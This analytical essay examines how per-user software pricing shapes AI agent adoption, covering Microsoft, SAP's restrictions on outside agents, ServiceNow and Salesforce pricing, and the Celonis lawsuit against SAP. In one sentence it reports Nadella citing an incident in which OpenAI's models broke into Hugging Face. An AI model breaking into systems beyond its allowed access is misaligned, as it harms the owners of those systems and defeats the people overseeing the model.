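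Microsoft's owners can at least weigh gains on OpenAI against losses on Office, but its managers may not see it that way. When Stratechery's Ben Thompson suggested that Nadella the investor must have quarrelled with Nadella the operator over OpenAI, Nadella answered that Microsoft is an operating company and that "investment is just more of an accident". The people who run Office presumably care about Office seats, and a rise in OpenAI's value doesn't help them meet their targets.

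Outsiders may soon find it harder to tell whether Microsoft's software business is paying for its cloud business or the reverse. AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*, a summary of the results for the quarter to September, lists a segment called "Agents and Infra" with revenue of $76.8 billion, or 83% of Microsoft's total. If the summary is right, the segment must combine most of Office with most of Azure.

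### Could seat income protect workers?

Several economists have argued that companies develop too much technology that replaces workers and too little that helps them. If they are right, software firms with millions of seats might look like a useful counterweight, because they are among the few businesses that earn more when other companies employ more people.

In *The Wrong Kind of AI?* (2020), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argue that firms may automate more than is good for society, partly because employers often pay workers more than they could earn elsewhere. If an employer replaces a worker who earns $50 an hour with a machine that costs $45, it saves $5. But if the worker's next best job pays $35, society has spent $45 to free an hour of work worth $35, and is $10 worse off. Taxes also encourage automation. With Andrea Manera, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that the United States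 taxed labour at more than 25% but equipment and software at only about 5%.

Erik Brynjolfsson's *The Turing Trap* (2022) takes its name from Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person. Brynjolfsson argues that machines that imitate people tend to substitute for them, which reduces workers' wages and bargaining power, while machines that let people do new things make workers more valuable. The trap is that people who lose their economic power also lose their political power, and then can't change the outcome. He thinks researchers, managers and governments all favour imitation too much. He argues that if the ancient Greeks had automated everything they did, they would have had a lot of leisure but none of the inventions since.

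In *Steering Technological Progress* (2020), Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz ask when a government should intervene in the development of technology. If it could compensate the losers without cost, it should let firms develop whatever is most productive and share out the proceeds. Because real compensation is expensive and incomplete, they conclude that somewhat less efficient technology can be worth accepting if it raises demand for workers, especially poorly paid ones.

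None of this work relies on software subscriptions, nor should it. In the running example, a vendor earns about $288 a year in gross profit from each seat, so that is the most it would give up to keep one person employed. A vendor that expects to earn more than that from an agent doing the same job would prefer that the agent replace the worker.

Seat income therefore deters a vendor from selling an agent only when the agent would earn it very little. Agents earn very little when many companies sell similar ones, and then a vendor that refuses to sell its own can't stop its customers from buying another. A vendor with no rivals could delay an agent, but it could also charge much more for it, so the agent's profits would soon exceed the profits from seats.

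Seats may matter more than this suggests, because they affect which products a software firm builds first, and how. Microsoft sold its Copilot assistant to individual users from the start, as you would expect from a company with hundreds of millions of seats, so thousands of engineers worked on helping a person write an email before anyone worked on sending it without that person. A company that already charges per user will tend to look for what else the user might want. This probably affected the first few years of office AI, though it's hard to separate from the effect of early models not being good enough to work alone.

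Seat counts are also a poor measure of what Brynjolfsson and the others care about. A vendor earns the same from a hundred badly paid clerks as from a hundred well-paid analysts using the same licence, so it has an interest in how many people log in but not in their wages, their skills or whether they enjoy the work.

### Does Nadella doubt AGI, or does he need to?

Nadella has been more sceptical of AGI than his competitors. In February 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel that companies were benchmark hacking when they announced they had reached AGI, and that the real test would be economic growth of 10% a year. He also said, "Don't conflate knowledge worker with knowledge work," explaining that agents might take over today's tasks, such as sorting email, and people would move on to other ones.

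In the November interview, Dwarkesh Patel described a model that learns on the job. Copies of it would work throughout the economy, and what each copy learned would improve the rest, so the company that owned it would keep pulling further ahead. Nadella agreed that if one model saw all the data and kept learning from it, that would be "game set match". He didn't expect this to happen, because customers already use many models and he thought no single one would win in every industry, country and type of work at once. He compared models to databases, where people used to expect one product to take over, but several kinds survived.

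This is convenient for Microsoft. If Patel's model arrived and belonged to another company, most of what Microsoft sells would be worth much less. At the time of the interview, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI was another reason. Under the agreement they had signed two weeks earlier, OpenAI would share its revenue with Microsoft only until a panel of experts confirmed that OpenAI had built AGI.

The April 2026 agreement removed that reason. OpenAI's payments now continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", in the words of both companies' announcements, including OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*. If the contract had caused Nadella's doubts, he would probably have softened afterwards, but he didn't really. In June he told Stratechery that two leading models are enough if you believe there will be only two firms, but that he expects at least as many firms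 as today, each training its own AI on what its staff know.

Microsoft's wider interests don't clearly favour doubt that AGI is near, either. Belief that it is near raises the value of Microsoft's shares in OpenAI and Anthropic and encourages customers to reserve computing on Azure. Suleyman's forecasts are much bolder than Nadella's, so the company evidently doesn't require its executives to agree. People who expect AGI soon also have interests. Developers need large forecasts to raise money, and Nadella politely made this point about OpenAI's forecasts. Dwarkesh Patel has invested in Mechanize, a start-up that says it aims to automate all work.

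Microsoft's spending is better evidence of its expectations than what Nadella says about AGI. Dylan Patel asked him why Microsoft had given up data-centre sites in the second half of 2024, which Google, Meta, Amazon and Oracle then took. Nadella said he didn't want to build for one model developer, or for one model design that the next breakthrough might make obsolete. This was an expensive choice if AGI was close, since Microsoft is now short of computing and has had to turn customers away. If Nadella had privately expected one model to take over the economy, he would be unlikely to have given up the sites, because Microsoft owned a quarter of the company most likely to build that model.

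So he probably believes what he says. By June 2026 Microsoft had committed $444 billion to leases, including interest, and another $194 billion to purchases that are mostly for data centres. He is betting that AI will be enormous and that no single company will own it, and Microsoft has far more to lose than OpenAI if he is wrong about the second part.

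## How have software firms responded?

Since 2025, the large software firms have eagerly sold their own agents, while several have also restricted other companies' agents or charged for their access. A firm that mainly fears losing per-user subscriptions has an incentive to launch agents late, design them to need a person, and obstruct other companies' agents. If it mainly fears its rivals, it has an incentive to launch early, charge for the work its agents do, and let outside agents in for a fee.

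### Seats plus usage

In June, Stratechery's Ben Thompson asked Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella whether a mix of per-user and usage pricing was the future of software, and Nadella replied "100%". Microsoft will keep selling per-user licenses such as its $99 E7 bundle, but Nadella said it would also charge by use, for instance when its Cowork agent queries Work IQ, the store of a company's mail, files and meetings behind Microsoft 365.

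Nadella gave two reasons for keeping seats as part of Microsoft's pricing. Finance departments dislike unpredictable bills, so a seat that includes a fixed amount of usage is easier to budget for. And a company that starts using an agent immediately has to secure it, monitor it and give it an isolated place to run, which would mean finding five separate products if Microsoft didn't bundle them. Thompson suggested that the E7 bundle was instead an attempt to raise revenue per user because the number of users would shrink over time. Nadella repeated the point about budgets and didn't address the possible decline in users. The bundle would make sense for Microsoft even if seats kept growing, as they did last year, so it is weak evidence about whether Microsoft expects to lose them.

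Usage pricing also encourages customers to use less. "Once you have consumption, everyone will optimize," Nadella said. He expects companies to buy new Windows machines with powerful chips partly for "unmetered intelligence", meaning agents that run on an employee's own computer and add nothing to the cloud bill. Microsoft would earn money once from each machine but nothing from each task. Model developers are also adding usage charges. PYMNTS's *ServiceNow, SAP and Workday Make AI Agents Pay to Play* (2026) mentions that Anthropic has begun charging enterprise customers according to how much AI they use, and that this is straining budgets at large companies.

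Salesforce has changed how it charges for AI agents. It launched Agentforce in 2024 at $2 per conversation, whether or not the agent solved the customer's problem. In May 2025 it added credits that work out at 10 cents per action, such as looking up an order or updating a record. The main business edition of its sales program had a list price of $175 per user per month after that summer's increase. To replace the revenue from one lost seat, an agent would have to perform 1,750 actions a month, or about 80 every working day. It would reach 80 by handling ten enquiries a day with eight actions each.

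Salesforce has also been including agents in the licences it sells for people, which makes customers' bills predictable. But an agent that comes only with a person's licence gives the customer a reason to keep paying for that licence, so this is one of the few pricing decisions that the replacement effect would predict.

### Paying for results

Outcome pricing has spread furthest in customer support, where results are easy to count. In 2025 Intercom charged 99 cents for each conversation that its Fin agent resolved, and its competitor Zendesk charged $1.50 to customers who committed to a volume in advance. Intercom counts a conversation as resolved if the person says the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help, so the count can include people who gave up in frustration.

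At these prices, a support vendor earns more from the agent than from the seat of the worker it replaces. Suppose a support worker with a $100-a-month seat resolves 300 conversations a month, and Fin takes over all of them. Intercom would lose $100 in monthly seat revenue and gain $297 in usage revenue. Using the margins from the earlier example (80% on seats and 50% on usage), its monthly gross profit would rise from $80 to about $149. The replacement effect is weak when the new profit is this much larger than the old one, which may be why established support vendors adopted outcome pricing alongside start-ups such as Sierra that had no seat revenue to lose.

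Under outcome pricing, the vendor bears the computing cost of conversations its agent fails to resolve, so only a vendor that trusts its agent can afford to sell this way. If the agent resolves a share *q* of conversations at a price *p* per resolution, and each attempt costs *c* in computing, the vendor earns an average of *qp* − *c* per conversation. With a price of 99 cents and a cost of 20 cents, it earns about 30 cents if the agent resolves half of conversations and about 10 cents if it resolves 30%, and it loses money if the agent resolves fewer than about 20%.

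Nadella told Stratechery that Microsoft would be "thrilled" by some outcome pricing, but he doesn't expect it to spread far. "Outcome-based pricing is also called royalty," he said, and a customer who gets a great result doesn't want to share it. This is a good objection to a price that rises with the customer's gain, such as 2% of whatever a purchasing agent saves, but a poor one to a fixed price of 99 cents per solved query, because the customer knows what a person's answer would have cost and keeps the difference. Nadella also has a reason to prefer usage pricing, because the customer then pays for the computing even when the agent fails.

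### Rules for outside agents

An agent from another company can read and update an application's data without anyone buying a seat for it. Several firms set terms for this access in the spring of 2026. PYMNTS and *Enterprise Software Giants Are Changing the Rules on AI Agent Access* (Carey, 2026) described these terms in May.

| Firm | Terms for outside agents | Since |
|---|---|---|
| SAP | Only through routes that SAP endorses | April 2026 |
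| ServiceNow | Through a layer called Action Fabric, with a charge for each operation | May 2026 |
| Datadog (monitoring software) | At most 5,000 requests a day or 50,000 a month through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), with exceptions | In place by May 2026 |
| Workday | No charge announced by mid-May, though its chief executive, Aneel Bhusri, saw considerable financial upside in one | – |
| Salesforce, customer records | Direct access through a product called Headless 360 | April 2026 |
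| Salesforce, Slack messages | Searches allowed, but no long-term copies | Mid-2025 |

SAP has gone furthest. In its API policy, SAP (2026) prohibits customers from connecting its APIs to AI systems that "plan, select, or execute sequences of API calls", except through routes it has endorsed. SAP may slow, suspend or cut off access for anyone who breaks this rule, and customers may not get around the rule with their own code or an intermediary.

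According to Forrester's *SAP Is Attempting To Become The Gatekeeper Of Enterprise AI* (2026), when a finance team asks Microsoft's Copilot to look something up in its SAP accounts, Copilot has to pass the request to Joule, one of SAP's own agents. Joule then interprets the request and fetches the data. Because two models process one request, the customer pays for inference twice and waits longer (Techzine, 2026). The extra step can also make the result less reliable, which matters for tasks such as disputing a fraudulent card charge, where a company wants the same steps in the same order every time. Salesforce and ServiceNow let an outside agent start a fixed procedure directly, but at SAP a model first has to decide what the request means.

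Thomas Saueressig, SAP's chief customer officer, told Techzine that companies should use ordinary automation instead of an agent for rule-based processes like this. That works unless the dispute reaches an outside agent first, because the policy doesn't allow that agent to call the API. SAP also sells access through a gateway that uses the MCP standard. Techzine reports that the gateway adds a cost per call and gives agents the data without the business context that Joule has.

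Christian Klein, SAP's chief executive, has tried to reassure customers that they would not pay for access to their own data. He promised in ERP Today's *SAP API Policy Raises New Questions About ERP Integration and AI Access* that SAP would provide the APIs while slowing down "mass data requests or millions of calls". Carey warned buyers not to rely on these assurances because the written policy didn't match them. Klein's promise can be consistent with the policy, since SAP could leave the data free and charge for the means of reaching it.

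SAP's customers have been surprised before, as in 2017, when a British judge ruled that the drinks company Diageo owed SAP more than £54 million because people using Salesforce had indirectly accessed data in SAP. SAP introduced a different licence for such access the following year. The German-speaking users' group, DSAG, responded to the 2026 policy by asking for contractual clarity, published thresholds for fair use and protection for existing connections, according to CustomerThink's *SAP Draws a Perimeter around Agentic AI*.

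SAP has since softened its explanation of the policy. In slides for customers from late May, SAP (2026) says they can use any company's AI that connects through the gateway or the protocol for talking to Joule. It also promises to discuss problems before restricting anyone and says there are no automatic blocks. The exception is ODP-RFC, an old interface that many customers use to copy data out of SAP in bulk. SAP released a patch on 9 June that blocks this use, and customers can postpone it only until 31 December 2026. By late October, SAP's technology chief, Philipp Herzig, was describing an open strategy with "full interoperability" for outside agents, according to Tredger (2026), in *SAP beefs up Business AI Platform and Joule to drive agentic AI adoption*. But he meant that outside agents would connect through SAP's own agent gateway, so SAP still controls their access.

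The price of using that entrance after 2026 is unclear. SAP made its tools for building agents and its connections between outside agents and Joule free until the end of 2026, and it hadn't published prices for 2027 when Forrester wrote in May. The free period ends on the same day as the option to postpone the patch.

### Load, security or revenue?

SAP says the policy protects its systems. Its slides describe fast-growing automated traffic that APIs designed for simple requests can't handle, and "shadow agents" that bypass a company's usual security. Carey notes that an agent can indeed make thousands of calls in a session, far more than any clerk.

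But load would only justify a limit on the rate of calls, which Datadog has and SAP already applies to some of its products. SAP's policy excludes unapproved agents however few calls they make, even one that reads a single invoice a day. SAP's own Joule agents put load on the same systems. SAP's evidence also doesn't quite fit, because one of its charts shows bots that fetch data in bursts to train models or look up facts for them, which sounds more like web crawlers than like a customer's agent posting an invoice.

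Security is a better reason. An agent chooses its own sequence of steps, so SAP can't test every sequence in advance, and a mistaken entry in a company's accounts can be expensive to undo. A gateway that checks each agent's identity and records what it does would help. Security would therefore justify the MCP gateway, but it wouldn't explain why an agent needs Joule to interpret its requests before it can use SAP's business context, or why SAP bans using the APIs for competitive analysis. Software contracts often include such bans, though.

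Forrester thinks SAP restricted access because it was losing. A DSAG survey that Techzine cites found only 3% of SAP customers using Joule in production, while 77% of the SAP customers who were active in AI used Microsoft Copilot. Saueressig objected that fewer than 100 organisations took part. Forrester's other evidence is that SAP gave away its agent tools and set up a €100 million fund for partners who help customers adopt AI. Forrester and Techzine both argue that a firm with better agents could have charged for them and let customers choose.

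SAP seems to have used the free period to give its own agents time to catch up before customers settled on someone else's. If it had wanted immediate revenue from outside agents, it would have charged them from the start of 2026, as ServiceNow did. That motive matches what the replacement effect predicts for a vendor with valuable data.

By contrast, ServiceNow's operating chief, Amit Zavery, confirmed that the company would charge customers for each operation an outside agent completes. Mark Murphy, an analyst at JPMorgan, called this effectively a tax on customers for using data they already keep in ServiceNow. Some charge is reasonable because each operation costs ServiceNow something to run, but outsiders can't tell how much of the fee covers that cost.

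The Slack restrictions are harder to interpret. March (2025), in *Salesforce Is Not the Only Tech Provider Blocking AI Tools*, reported that Salesforce, which owns Slack, would stop outside AI applications from indexing, copying or storing messages long term. Salesforce said it was reinforcing safeguards for customers' data. Critics replied that customers, who write the messages and pay for the platform, should be able to use those messages with any AI they like. One critic, Tony Stanhope of Granite Data Pro, estimated that exporting a full archive could take over a year.

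The privacy reason has some merit, because a copy held elsewhere may survive after someone deletes a message or loses the right to read it. In October 2025 Slack introduced a way for AI tools to search messages without storing them, which is consistent with that reason. But the rule makes it harder for companies such as Glean, which sells search across all of a firm's applications, to compete with Salesforce's own AI. Either motive would have led to roughly the same rule. Salesforce's decision to open its customer records to outside agents in spring 2026, with more than 60 new tools that they can call through MCP, may be better evidence of its motives.

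### Celonis against SAP

Celonis, a German company, sells process mining software, which analyses the records in systems like SAP's to find where a company's procedures stall. This software needs the same kind of access to those systems as AI agents do. SAP bought Signavio, a competitor of Celonis, in 2021. Celonis sued SAP in California in March 2025, alleging that SAP had since made it unreliable or too expensive for customers to get their data to anyone but Signavio. SAP denies this.

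TechTarget's *SAP agrees to allow Celonis data access until case resolved* (2025) reports that, until the case ends, SAP has agreed not to interfere with Celonis's data extraction tool or charge customers extra for using it. The agreement doesn't cover agents from other companies.

In October 2025 the judge, Vince Chhabria, let most of Celonis's claims against SAP proceed. *Cracks in the Data Door*, by Albertson, Ensign and Ostrau, covers the two arguments that matter most for agents. SAP argued that data access is just a feature of its accounting software, so there is no separate market for it to monopolise. Celonis argued that customers who already own SAP's software form a separate market for getting the data out. Chhabria found Celonis's argument plausible enough for the case to continue, but put off a final decision until both sides had produced evidence.

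Chhabria said the alleged violation is restricting customers' access to their own data, not refusing to deal with Celonis. That distinction matters because American courts seldom make a company help a competitor, and Marcus Harris, a lawyer TechTarget interviewed, found SAP persuasive on this. If Chhabria's reasoning survives, it applies easily to customers who want Copilot to read their own accounts. Albertson and colleagues also say that a platform may be acting unlawfully if it combines restrictions with aggressive pricing or bundling. SAP's 2026 policy, which limits outside agents while SAP's own tools are free, looks somewhat like that combination, although the lawsuit is about earlier conduct.

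Harris thinks SAP can't credibly claim to own customers' data but could still set terms for access to it, including a fee. A win for Celonis might therefore end outright bans on access but leave charges like ServiceNow's in place.

In 2025 Chhabria set the trial for 7 December 2026. In February 2026 he separated SAP's patent counterclaims from the antitrust case, according to MLex's *Celonis's US antitrust claims severed from SAP's patent counterclaims* (2026). Celonis has since tried to add trade secret claims, and SAP has asked a German court to clear it of them, as ip fray's *Next transatlantic long-arm fight* (2026) reports. Even if the trial starts on time, appeals could last for years.

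### From assistants to agents

A software firm that charges per user should prefer AI assistants, because an assistant needs a person to use it. Microsoft started with an assistant but has kept moving away from that model. Its CEO, Satya Nadella, told Stratechery that the company began with chat, then added Cowork, which carries out whole tasks, and now has "autopilots", which keep working in the background. He compared autopilots to a business version of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent.

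Microsoft seems to have moved to coding agents partly because Anthropic did. Nadella said Microsoft's coding tools began with suggestions that complete a programmer's line, then added chat and tasks. Anthropic's agent changed the market by working through a whole programming job in a loop. Microsoft followed, as one would expect of an incumbent once a rival has launched. Its delay isn't strong evidence that it was protecting its per-seat sales, because Anthropic also had a model that was unusually good at this work.

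SAP's marketing is bolder than the seat argument would suggest. In October, Klein announced that the "Autonomous Enterprise has arrived". According to Forrester, one SAP product cuts the time a company takes to close its accounts from weeks to days by making and reconciling journal entries automatically. SAP calls this product an assistant, its term for software that manages a group of specialised agents. SAP's customers are more reassuring about their staff. The head of procurement at the drug company Novartis, which is testing an assistant for buying supplies, told SAP (2026) that agents should do the manual work so that his staff can concentrate on strategy and suppliers. This is a hope about a pilot, quoted in a press release, and we can't tell from it how many buyers Novartis will need.

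Assistants are still Microsoft's best-selling office AI products. *Microsoft CEO Nadella Touts AI Model Choice, Resilience* (Millward, 2026) reports that Copilot had passed 30 million paid seats by July, with net additions more than doubling in a quarter. Microsoft is building autopilots even though it has this large and growing seat business to protect.

### Swappable models and partnerships

Microsoft now separates the model from the software around it, which it calls the harness. Nadella told investors in July that "every model is substitutable" as a result. He gave cost and resilience as the reasons, arguing that a company shouldn't have to stop work because one supplier's model refuses a request or becomes unavailable. He also argued that customers may need a second model to fix problems the first one caused, citing an incident in which OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a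 site that hosts AI models.

Microsoft reports that its own small coding model used about 10% fewer tokens (the units of text that models process) in GitHub Copilot and matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on common Excel tasks for less money. Being able to switch between models also weakens the model developers' bargaining position.

Microsoft's offer to customers is less neutral than it looks. Microsoft wants companies to train models on their own work, so that what their staff know stays with them and doesn't improve a developer's general model. But Nadella agreed with Thompson that this deep customisation works only with Microsoft's own models, so a company that spends two years training one will find it hard to leave. Herzig of SAP said more openly that tailoring AI to a particular use inevitably brings some lock-in. SAP also advertises choice, with more than 70 models in its tool for building agents,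 according to EconoTimes' *SAP Clients Weigh AI Model Origins as Governance Questions Grow* (2026).

Microsoft is also using OpenAI's technology to improve the models meant to replace it. Nadella said some of the gains in Microsoft's models come from distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, with OpenAI's technology used in the last stage of training. Microsoft's rights to that technology end in 2032, so it has about five years to make its own models good enough to take over.

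Other software firms have partnered with model developers. In October 2025 Salesforce agreed to offer Anthropic's Claude within Agentforce, particularly to regulated industries such as finance, and to connect it more closely to Slack. It announced a similar partnership with OpenAI at the same time. ServiceNow chose Claude as the first outside agent for Action Fabric, and its connector lets Claude Cowork use ServiceNow's workflows directly.

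The firms say they are giving customers the models they want. They also have little choice, since customers will use Claude anyway, and a vendor is better off with Claude working inside its product than around it. But employees may get used to asking Claude for everything and stop caring which program holds the data. Salesforce is partly protected against this because its venture fund has held a stake in Anthropic since 2023. The replacement effect alone would have led both firms to keep Claude out, so these partnerships are good evidence that competition is overriding it.

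### Does any of this slow automation?

A charge for outside agents slows automation only if it uses up most of the savings. Suppose a clerk who costs $30 an hour takes six minutes to process an invoice, at a labour cost of $3. An agent can do it for 50 cents, including the time someone spends checking. If the agent needs ten operations per invoice and the vendor charges 10 cents for each, the total is $1.50, half the cost of the clerk. But if a task takes the clerk one minute, the labour costs only 50 cents. An agent that costs 30 cents and needs three operations would bring the total to 60 cents, so the clerk would keep doing the task.

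Fees therefore mostly prevent the automation that saves least. This is close to Acemoglu's so-so automation, so stopping it may do little harm.

The fee also gives the vendor more reason to automate the work. A clerk who works 1,600 hours a year processes 16,000 invoices. At $1 per invoice, an agent that replaces the clerk brings the vendor $16,000 a year, compared with $360 from a $30-a-month seat. Competition would push the fee down, but the vendor gets more revenue from the agent than from the seat at any fee above about 2.3 cents per invoice. A software firm that charges this way has nearly the same interest in automation as a model developer. Bhusri and ServiceNow's executives presumably see this, which would explain why they talk about outside agents as an opportunity.

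Restrictions like SAP's could slow automation more, because a company can't pay to avoid them. Companies that run SAP can't easily switch, and if Joule's agents are worse than the ones they would have chosen, people will keep doing some tasks for longer. Uncertainty probably matters even more. In May, Forrester advised SAP's customers to freeze new multi-year deals for outside AI that depends on SAP data, including Copilot for Finance and Salesforce's Agentforce, until SAP agrees to exceptions in writing. It also told them to try SAP's tools while these are free. At firms that follow such advice, the policy may have delayed other companies' agents by a year or so while encouraging automation with SAP's.

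Customers choosing a new system can favour suppliers that allow outside agents, and Salesforce and ServiceNow have made this openness a selling point. At SAP's conference, the company's partners told Techzine that they didn't expect SAP's approach to last. Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, has warned software firms that they could lose ground by protecting their existing customer base, though Amazon earns money when agents run on its computers.

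Model developers can also avoid the API altogether by building an agent that logs in to SAP and clicks through the screens as a person would. But SAP bans "impersonation techniques" for getting around its API rules, so a cautious company might not risk using such an agent. The agent would normally need a user account, so SAP might even sell a seat.

Regulators have moved more slowly than the software firms. In July 2026 the European Commission closed an antitrust case against SAP, which did not concern agents, without a fine after SAP promised to make it easier for some customers to cancel maintenance contracts or switch to other providers, according to trend.at's *SAP wendet EU-Kartellstrafe durch Zugeständnisse ab* (2026). The EU's Data Act, most of which took effect in September 2025, gives cloud customers a right to move their data to another provider, and was due to ban switching charges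 from January 2027. SAP acknowledges in its policy that it must obey such laws. But the right to move data to another provider is different from the right to let someone else's agent work on it every day, which is what most companies that use agents want.
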